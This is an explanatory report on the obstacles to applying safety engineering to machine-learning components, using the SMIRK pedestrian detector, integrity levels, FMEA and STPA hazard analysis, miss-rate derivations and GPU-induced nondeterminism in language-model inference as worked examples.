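# Applying Safety Engineering to Machine-Learning Components: The Main Obstacles

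## What safety engineering expects of a component and what machine learning changes

Safety engineering deals with machines whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Safety engineers work on flight controls, railway signals, chemical plants, industrial robots and radiotherapy machines. They have to show that such a machine will rarely fail dangerously before anyone relies on it. Their record is good. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, someone who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to an airline-industry figure cited in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That record depends on components for which one person wrote down the intended behaviour and another person checked it.

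In machine learning, a developer collects examples, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them. Engineers use this method for functions that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. An ML component consists of a model made this way and the processing of its inputs and outputs.

A committee led by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the 2025 report, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the United States on science and technology, released it that October, and it describes the field as of the end of 2024. Its main finding is that ML researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and hardly talk to each other. The committee also found that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards,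 partly because statistical learning gives little weight to rare events, and it called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. The report describes the problems well and sets out a research agenda, but it has few solutions for an engineer who must certify a product next year.

### A pedestrian detector that can brake a car

SMIRK, a small driver-assistance system, illustrates the difficulty. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish research institutes and engineering firms built it so that they could publish a complete safety argument for one ML component. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

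A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the car is on course to hit one within four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second network checks whether the image resembles those used in training, and a few hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined result passes a threshold, the car brakes at full force.

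Every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety argument required 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

### Hazards, risk and integrity levels

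A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, though engineers in the process industries often use the word for the source of the harm, such as a toxic gas or a rotating drum. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK in a workshop. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it may brake hard for no reason, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A developer who makes the network more likely to report a pedestrian will get fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking.

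Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Society tolerates some risk, and how much depends on the setting. For example, the same aircraft may face different limits in commercial and military use. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, so even a safe system carries some risk.

Where the risk is too high, engineers add a safety function, a function that the system relies on to reach or keep a safe state. A valve that shuts when pressure climbs is one. They then give the function an integrity level, which is the grade of rigour they demand of it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the failure rates that go with them when a function runs continuously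 or has to act at least once a year:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions that act less often than once a year, the standard counts failures per demand. A shutdown valve that fails once in 200 demands is within SIL 2. If one demand comes each year, the plant can expect one hazardous event in 200 years. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it. Carmakers and aircraft makers apply the same idea, using automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) and design assurance levels (DAL) respectively.

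A SIL specifies both a target failure rate and how strict the working methods must be. The target is not enough on its own because, as Lundteigen points out, engineers cannot derive from it how to structure the hardware, write the software or organise the reviews, and the failure-rate calculation leaves out some types of failure.

### Random failures and design faults

Hardware wears out, and nobody can predict which of a thousand pressure sensors will fail next month. But a manufacturer can count failures across the whole fleet and, under steady conditions, calculate a usable failure rate. Lundteigen reports that the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of operation in at least ten different applications before a manufacturer claims a proven record for a device. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that total.

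Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out, so the same circumstances cause the same failure every time, in every copy. Engineers call such failures systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that treating them as random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design problems behind them. Standards therefore try to reduce systematic faults by setting out how software should be developed. For software at SIL 3 and 4, for example, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated analysis of error-prone code, and developers who skip it must explain why. The assumption is that enough care will make the remaining faults negligible compared with the failure-rate target, though nobody measures how many remain.

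This arrangement grew out of an earlier dispute over software. Until the 1980s, simple relays carried out the logic of plant safety systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was opaque, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that people could change it too easily and that no one had agreed how to develop it safely. The industry responded with the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Engineers now raise several of the same objections to machine learning, in almost the same words, which is some reason for patience. The parallel is limited, though, because a programmer could at least write down what the relay logic did.

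A trained network's mistakes are systematic faults. If SMIRK's detector misses a man in a dark suit at 40 metres, it will miss him again in an identical image, barring small numerical differences between runs. The misses look random from outside because the images reaching the camera vary. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only for a particular mix of images. If dark suits or dusk become more common on the road, the rate changes even though the component is the same.

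### From hazard analysis to validation

The order of work is usually drawn as a V. Engineers work down the left side from general to detailed specifications, build the system at the bottom, and work up the right side with tests, each of which checks the system against the specification at the same level on the left.

Hazard analysis comes at the top left. Specialists from several disciplines assess what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. From this they derive the safety functions and their integrity levels, and write them into a safety requirements specification. Lundteigen traces one such requirement, that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure, down through the design. At the next step, the architects decide which controller runs the shutdown logic and which modules carry the signals. One step further down, the pressure reading comes from sensor PT-101,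 wired to node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5, and the command goes to valve XV-101. Anyone who doubts that the plant meets the requirement can trace it from the specification to the wiring.

Engineers test single modules, then modules together, then the whole system. Verification checks whether a component meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements and the finished system serve the intended safe purpose, which is necessary because a team can perfectly meet a bad requirement. A mistake found during final testing is far more expensive to correct than one caught in the requirements.

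The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor, a person or body independent of the developer, judges the evidence. Assessors spot-check the main documents and question the people who wrote them, so they depend heavily on being able to pick any requirement and trace it through the documents.

### How an ML component comes about

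SMIRK's pedestrian detector began as a publicly available neural-network design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training sets those numbers using images labelled with the right answer, here a box around the pedestrian, rather than a description of what a pedestrian looks like. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. SMIRK's developers stopped after ten passes through their training images.

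Borg and colleagues generated the data in the simulator. They ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. In another 100 scenarios, cones, cubes and other simple shapes crossed the road, and the car should not brake for these. They divided the data into three sets: development data to build the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data that the developers never touched. No figure appears in more than one set. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data, so the final test includes kinds of pedestrian that were absent from training. This is stricter than the common practice of dividing all images at random, although eight simulated figures are still a very small sample of the variety among people.

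The network gives each detection a confidence score. After training, the team itself had to choose the minimum score that would count as a pedestrian, because the training algorithm did not set it. Using 27,843 images held back from the development data, the team chose 0.448, which kept false detections below one per thousand images with some margin. Engineers from a different company, who had not taken part in development, then tested the model on the verification data.

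The result is a file of about 14 megabytes. Once the developers freeze it, its parameters no longer change, so it doesn't learn on the road. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes such "learned" models from "learning" ones, which keep adapting in service, and will at first approve only learned models. An assessor can at least identify a frozen model, store it and test it again. The model may still behave slightly differently on the aircraft or car than on the training computer, because the hardware and software differ, and engineers have to check for that separately.

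### The assumptions that no longer hold

Conventional practice assumes that somebody has written down what the component should do. SMIRK has a written requirement that its detector shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. A human reader can understand this, but it does not define which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, and nobody can supply that definition. The working specification, as the National Academies put it, "is a set of training examples".

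Training examples never cover every case, and the developer has to hope that the model behaves sensibly in the cases they miss. The examples can also contain patterns that no one meant to specify. One image classifier distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background, because the bears in its training pictures tended to stand in snow. Lundteigen lists the lack of a specification first among the reasons AI fits badly with the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which she reads as not permitting AI.

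Machine learning also makes requirements harder to trace. In the reactor example, a requirement can be traced to a particular channel on a particular card. In the detector, no parameter or readable group of parameters implements "identify children". Borg and colleagues trace their requirements to the data instead. A table links most of the safety requirements to demands on the images, for instance that they show every type of pedestrian in the ODD at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The table is useful because an assessor can check it and it shows that the team supplied relevant examples, but it doesn't show whether the network learned the right thing from them. Repairs are harder too, because a programmer can correct a single faulty line of code, whereas a developer who adds images of children and retrains may change all 7.5 million parameters, including those needed to detect adults.

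Testers of conventional safety software also measure how much of the program's structure their tests have exercised. This measure is close to worthless for a neural network, since a single input can exercise the whole network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

Finally, safety engineers expect evidence to stay valid after release as long as nobody alters the product. Evidence about an ML component can become invalid even when the product stays the same, because the data the model processes in use may differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install in one that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas. Conditions that were rare in the training data are common at the second hospital, so the error rate rises.

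The obvious remedy is to keep collecting new data and retraining, which the committee considers a requirement for any system that will encounter new things. But retraining produces a new component, so the developer must gather much of the safety evidence again. Even in conventional practice, a software upgrade can invalidate years of field data, and maintaining a model this way means upgrading it repeatedly. A developer who freezes the model instead can keep the existing evidence, but it becomes less relevant as operating conditions change.

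### Whether the trouble is randomness

Critics often attribute these difficulties to unpredictability. Khlaaf gives the "non-deterministic behavior" of ML models as a reason why hardware safety methods do not suit them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, disagree. They write that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" but statistically consistent with the training data, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. However, no set of human-written requirements underlies those responses.

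The paper is right on its main point, though its three writers work for organizations that want to put ML on aircraft. A frozen network is a fixed calculation, and an engineer can run it repeatedly on the same image and study the output. The difficulty is showing, without a specification to check against, that the calculation gives acceptable answers on images nobody has collected yet. The paper's assurance that a network behaves consistently on similar inputs is less reassuring than it seems, because images that look alike to a person can be very different to the model. In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people can't see the difference, and a leading network of its day classified the result as an ostrich.

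The amount of missing evidence is hard to quantify. The National Academies compare the accuracy of a strong image classifier, 97.0 percent on a standard collection of photographs, with a typical safety target of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing ML methods alone cannot bridge the gap. The conclusion is sound, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier's errors are counted per image, while the safety target, if it follows IEC 61508, is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. SMIRK's requirements let the detector miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but the camera delivers ten images a second, so the detector may find a pedestrian in the next image after missing them in the last. How much the extra images help depends on whether the misses are independent, and the network may well keep missing a pedestrian it has missed once.

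Perfecting the component is only one way to make a system safe. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, uses the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a gas tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse, so a relief valve on a thinner tank may protect people better. By the same reasoning, engineers should treat a model as an unreliable part and design the rest of the system to catch its mistakes. The National Academies likewise suggest adding radar and other sensors that work when the camera fails.

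Safety then depends heavily on how the parts connect. SMIRK has a radar, but it cannot compensate when the network misses a pedestrian in the camera image, because the car brakes only if the network also reports a pedestrian. Adding more checks before braking makes ghost braking less likely but doesn't help a pedestrian the network has missed, whose remaining protection is the driver.

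## Identifying hazards and writing requirements for a learned function

Engineers analyze hazards before training a component, and the analysis starts in much the same way as it would for a programmed one. Researchers have mostly tried two methods on ML. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, the team starts from the harm and asks which control decisions could lead to it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of both, and SMIRK's pedestrian detector is simple enough to illustrate them.

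### FMEA: how each part can fail

An FMEA team lists what a component has to do, then the ways it can fail to do it. For each failure the team records the effect, the cause and any control that might detect it, and gives scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale the other way round, which would give priority to failures that are easy to detect.)

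SMIRK's detector has to report every pedestrian in the camera image and draw a box around each. A first attempt at the analysis might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Possible causes | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Car does not brake | Dark clothing, low sun, few similar training images | The driver |
| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Car brakes hard for nothing | An object shaped like a person | The second network, the plausibility rules |
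| Reports a pedestrian late | Car brakes but still hits the pedestrian | A half-hidden person, slow computation | The driver |
| Puts the box in the wrong place | Car may not brake | Badly drawn boxes in the training data | The driver |

The last column, which is the most useful, lists only the driver as a safeguard against a missed pedestrian, because SMIRK never brakes unless the detector reports one. The problem in the bottom row is less obvious. SMIRK's hand-written rules reject pedestrians that appear to be in mid-air, so the system could discard the detection of a real person if the network draws the box too high. A team that notices this before building anything can change the rules with little rework.

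The scores are harder to fill in. A miss plainly deserves 10 for severity and perhaps 9 for difficulty of detection. The team could look up failure records to score the likelihood of a pressure sensor failing, but the likelihood of a miss depends on who is on the road and in what light. A team could defend a 3 as easily as a 6, so the priority number, which is the product of the three scores, could be 270 or 540. A research scientist whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with social harms: "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely."

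The causes also differ in kind from those in a conventional FMEA. A corroded valve spring is a part that somebody can replace, whereas "dark clothing" describes the circumstances of a miss without identifying what went wrong in the network. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) offers a version of FMEA with a ready-made list of causes for AI, including label errors, reliance on misleading patterns, weak control of changes and people's excessive trust in automation. The list helps a team remember possible causes, but the team still has to find out which ones apply to its own network.

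### STPA: which decisions can lead to harm

An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, here the death of a pedestrian or an injury to someone in the car. It then names the hazards, which for SMIRK are failing to brake and ghost braking, and rewrites each as a constraint: the car must brake in time for a pedestrian in its path, and must not brake hard when there isn't one. Next the team draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information they use. The driver and SMIRK both control the brakes. SMIRK uses radar tracks and camera images, while the driver uses the view of the road and experience of how the car behaves.

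For each control action, such as full braking, the team then asks when it would be dangerous to omit the action, perform it wrongly, mistime it or stop it too soon. It also looks for circumstances that could cause each dangerous case.

Several problems are missing from the FMEA table. Someone has to decide whether the braking logic should release the brakes when the detector finds a pedestrian in one image and loses her in the next. Ghost braking is most dangerous with a lorry close behind. SMIRK's ODD excludes other traffic, but its sensors face forward, so the system cannot check that the road behind is empty. A driver whose car has braked correctly for months may also stop watching the road, which removes the last protection against a missed pedestrian even though every component works as designed.

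STPA is the better of the two methods for deciding what to build around the detector. It helps less with the detector itself, which appears in the diagram as a single box. The analysis ends at "the network misses the pedestrian" and doesn't show which pedestrians are missed or how often. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) suggests a technique called CV-HAZOP for finding the conditions that cause misses. Analysts model each step from scene to image to detection and apply guide words to it. Applied to light, for example, "less" leads to dusk and "more" to glare. Analysts can then add these conditions to the FMEA table as causes.

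### Harm with nothing broken

In most of these cases the camera, the computer and the code all work. Carmakers call the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system behaves as its engineers built it but not well enough for the situation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reviews 51 papers on ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for such problems. While the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics, ISO 21448 covers gaps in the specification, performance limits and foreseeable misuse. SMIRK could suffer from all of these. Its developers might forget to specify that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, its network might miss a man in a dark suit, and its driver might read a phone.

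The standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If a team knows that its detector does badly at dusk, it can add training images, fit a better sensor or exclude dusk from the ODD. It can't do any of this for a hazardous scenario that nobody has thought of, such as a person carrying a mattress. The team therefore has to search for unknown hazards as well as reduce known ones, and it never learns how many are left.

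Salay and colleagues suggest basing an estimate of the remaining risk on the 0.6 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US government catalogue of pre-crash situations does not account for. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers apply to automated ones. The assumption is doubtful for a learned detector, which can make mistakes no human driver would, such as making the car brake for a runner in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

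*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) suggests searching for hazards in four places: the world the car drives in, the data, the network's characteristics and the way engineers evaluate it. Evaluation matters because a test set without dusk images will hide a weakness at dusk. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which uses a pedestrian detector and a braking controller as its example, treats each failure as a mismatch between what people want, what engineers assume about the road and what the system does. Engineers can therefore respond to a failure by retraining the network, correcting the assumption or narrowing what they promise.

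A hazard analysis should produce requirements that someone can check. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) illustrates how hard this is. It analyzes neural networks for driving and, for the hazard of unseen conditions, sets the goal of "reliable detection and classification of objects in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". The goal is right, but it gives testers no criterion for deciding whether a detector has passed.

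### Why nobody can write down "detect pedestrians"

Part of the difficulty is that words like "pedestrian" are vague. It may be unclear whether the term includes someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram, or a person sitting on the kerb. Engineers can and should settle such questions in words. They can also specify how accurate the output must be. Salay and colleagues cite an example in which the requirement that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing leads to a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. A tester can check that accuracy, given a reliable record of where the pedestrians were.

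But neither kind of statement specifies how to get from an image to the answer. The training examples have to supply that part of the specification, so the people who label the images help write it. If they are instructed to skip anyone who is more than half hidden, the network will tend to fail to detect such people, even if the requirements document never mentions them. Missing boxes and wrong labels, which the National Academies list among the causes of poor performance, are therefore errors in the specification. An assessor should ask for the labelling instructions and an estimate of the labellers' error rate, as well as the written requirements.

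Even perfectly labeled training examples don't specify the right answers for inputs that fall between them. The National Academies describe the assumption used for these inputs, which is that their answers should fall between the examples' answers. They call this a form of smoothness and add that some ML algorithms have difficulty with it. It is also hard to define what "between" means for images.

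### From an ODD to a list of data

If data are part of the specification, engineers need requirements for the data too. The National Academies favour starting with the operational design domain. Engineers divide it into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, with the weather and the other road users specified. For each scenario and each ML component, they state how much training data they need and how the data must vary.

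"Clear daylight", for example, has to be specified as a range of sun heights and directions, with and without shadows across the road. Pedestrians have to vary in height, clothing, posture, speed and distance. Ten properties with four values each give more than a million combinations, which is too many to manage, so teams have to choose which ones matter. Hazard analysis should guide the choice. Salay and colleagues quote a data requirement from earlier research that calls for a "sufficient range of environmental factors" within the ODD but does not define what is sufficient.

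To decide how many images to collect, a team first trains the model on small samples and plots accuracy against the amount of data. It can extend the curve to estimate how many images a given accuracy would require. If the error rate halves each time the data grow tenfold, cutting errors from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would take about 2,000 times as many images. It may then be better to accept the errors and catch them elsewhere in the system. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as this kind of trade-off.

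Setting a separate target for each scenario also counters ordinary training's tendency to give rare events little weight, because the team has to collect enough data for the rare scenarios too. The National Academies also want a separate team to write its own data requirements for testing. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are sound. The committee found that engineers still lack good tools for this work.

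### From an acceptable risk to a miss rate

A requirement for the detector must also set a limit on how often it may miss a pedestrian. Suppose society will accept one missed pedestrian in ten million encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in 5 percent of frames (single camera images), and each encounter lasts ten frames, which is one second for SMIRK's camera. The car misses the pedestrian only if the detector fails in all ten frames. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of this is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³, which is about a million times lower than the target.

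Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that lasts for the whole encounter, such as clothing that the network never learned to recognise. A tenth of 5 percent is 0.5 percent, so the detector misses the person in every frame in about 1 encounter in 200. The miss rate per frame is still 5 percent, but the rate of completely missed encounters is 50,000 times the target rate.

| Share of misses with a lasting cause | Chance of missing the pedestrian |
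|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2 in a million | 1 in 10 million (the target) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |

A faster camera does not help when the cause of a miss lasts across frames, because the detector fails on the additional frames too. Halving the overall miss rate improves the bottom row only to 1 in 400.

The numbers are invented, but real detectors do miss an object for several frames in a row. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), tracking software usually assumes that detections in different frames are independent, but detections close together in time are "highly correlated". Other misses, studied in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019), last only one frame, and a system that uses several frames can repair them. In *Modeling Perception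 Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), simulated cars following another vehicle had fewer collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose, but only up to about 75 percent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. A good requirement should therefore limit how long the detector may lose a pedestrian, as well as the share of frames in which it misses one.

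Salay and colleagues worked through a full derivation for a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In their scenario, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. They used physics and simulation to show that a crash happens only if the moving car stops braking for about half a second. Because the tracking software forgets an object only after nine missed frames in a row, the detector would have to miss at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach to cause a crash. In tests on a public data set, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 frames from crowded scenes.

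After allowing for sampling error and assuming independent misses, they calculated an upper limit of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute nearly nine tenths of that limit, mainly because 67 frames are too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely. The team can therefore use the derivation to decide where to collect more data. It also simplifies retraining, because most of the argument stays the same and the team only has to measure the miss rates again.

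Salay and colleagues give their final result per frame, as 2.2 crashes in ten million. At ten frames a second, that allows a crash about every 125 hours, while even SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Some of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as a stopped car waiting at every junction. But the assumption that misses are independent is optimistic because, as they note, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If such cars accounted for one miss in ten, the limit would be about 1 crash in 200 approaches.

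Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements in a similar way for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The warning is only a backup to the pilot's observation, so the safety assessment permits a missed sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. If the images are independent, a miss rate of up to 12.4 percent per image would meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent and calculates that the test data should contain at least 26,393 independent samples.

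Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirement, provided that they test it on realistic sequences. This is only partly convincing. A network that missed every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others would satisfy the 10 percent requirement but fail 500 times too often. It would not meet Pai's separate requirement for whole taxi operations, which is the one that matters for safety. Testing that requirement takes much more data, however, because a long video of one sign counts as a single case. The method also leaves out false alarms for now, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

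### How practitioners use these methods

Evidence on how people carry out this work comes mostly from interviews. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of ML, such as discrimination. They explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using the examples of a car tyre and a new surgical technique respectively, and then discussed each method for ten minutes. Participants liked the structure of both. They found FMEA more familiar but noted that it covers little of how people interact with the system. They thought STPA covered this better but was harder to learn. One researcher said it was hard to get ML teams even to "write down a model of the entire system", which STPA requires at its second step.

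Participants expected their employers to be the greater obstacle. Companies reward product teams for launches, ethical reviews are sometimes optional, and the reviewers may have no power to act on what they find. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Only two of the 30 participants were engineers and none had expertise in safety engineering, so the study is better evidence about technology companies than about FMEA or STPA. Companies that make brakes or aircraft already employ people to do hazard analysis and may not have the same cultural problem.

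In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), some of the same researchers later applied both methods themselves to the development of image generators. They relied on interviews and workshops, without the developers' full participation, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They say experts could have improved the analysis.

Carmakers have a different problem, which is keeping requirements up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly in Sweden, between March and June 2025. Requirements debt is the backlog that builds up when a system changes and its requirements do not. For example, a team might retrain a network to predict where pedestrians will go while the specification still covers only detecting them. Or it might replace a camera without updating the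 requirements for the software that combines camera and radar data. One interviewee said that regional versions of car safety tests had multiplied, which leaves a company with several sets of requirements for one product.

The study makes a good case that requirements change quickly, but a weaker one that the resulting debt does harm. Many of the quotations describe new sensors, rules or customer wishes, but few describe a particular requirement that became outdated and what happened next. The study also doesn't measure the debt. Still, it sensibly recommends keeping a register of overdue checks and updating the safety argument whenever the team retrains the model. Without these steps, a company's hazard analysis may no longer match the system it sells.

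### Hazard analysis with language models

Much of the effort in STPA goes into compiling long lists, which language models do quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that a model suggest the entries at each step and a developer choose among them. They tried this with GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholder groups, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

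Some of the results were useful, such as the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have thought of. However, they did not pursue it. They designed safeguards for only three of the 50, concerning personalisation, monitoring and the withdrawal of consent, and examined one control action in detail. They call the work a position paper, and it has no user study and no comparison with an expert's analysis of the same product. It therefore does not show how many real hazards the model missed, which an assessor would most want to know. Newer models would probably produce better lists, but would need the same comparison.

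The researchers also warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model and analyse hazards superficially. A list of 1,159 hazards makes this more likely, since few people will read all of it carefully. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. The dangers it identifies include unrecorded calls to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The tool has safeguards against these, which help an assessor trace how it produced a list of hazards. Someone still has to compare the list with an independent analysis, or with accidents that later occur, to find out what it leaves out.

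## Non-deterministic behaviour and how to control it

A miss rate measured in the laboratory is useful only if the detector behaves the same way in the car. Critics who call ML components non-deterministic use the word for four things, which have different causes and remedies.

Some systems are designed to choose their outputs partly at random. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. An operator can switch this sampling off by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

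Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model. Even when nothing is random by design, rounding errors can differ slightly between runs or machines. The same calculation can also take longer in one run than in another.

Strictly speaking, only sampling and rounding make the same model give different outputs for the same input. But engineers have to deal with all four, and the priorities depend on the product:

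| What varies | Detector built into a car | Language model on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | Absent | Normal, but the operator can switch it off |
| Rounding | Matters only for borderline detections | Can change the rest of an answer |
| Training seed | Matters at every retraining | Matters whenever the provider changes the model |
| Execution time | A late detection may be as bad as a miss | Usually an inconvenience |

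Rounding affects SMIRK's detector only if a confidence score falls almost exactly on the threshold of 0.448, and the detector scores a new image a tenth of a second later. In a language model, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A network's arithmetic is mostly long sums. Computers usually store the numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

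Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

In practice, the order of additions changes mostly because the software is optimised for speed. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work at once, and a small program called a kernel divides each operation among them. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may switch to a kernel that splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. One user's answer can therefore depend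 on how many other people are using the server.

The choice of kernel also depends on the hardware. Some software tries several versions of a kernel on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on three types of Nvidia GPU. The fastest settings were the same on all three for only 3 of 9 typical calculations, and repeating the search on one GPU gave a different result for 1 of the 9. The GPUs' specialised matrix units also round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next, in ways Nvidia does not document.

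Splitting a model across several GPUs changes the order of addition again, because each GPU first adds up its own share. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran one language model on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Changing only the number of GPUs made the model's accuracy on a mathematics test vary by more than 4 percent.

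Thinking Machines found that chance inside the GPU rarely causes non-deterministic output when language models run, although it is a popular explanation. The idea is that the order of a sum might depend on which core finishes first. When the researchers repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, they got identical results every time. An embedded detector that processes one image at a time, with the same kernels on the same type of processor, should therefore give the same output whenever it gets the same image.

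### A thousand identical requests

The Thinking Machines researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

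Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment shows a failure of repeatability, not of safety. It would still trouble an assessor, because the system could pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday though nobody had changed anything, and investigators might be unable to reproduce the output that caused an accident.

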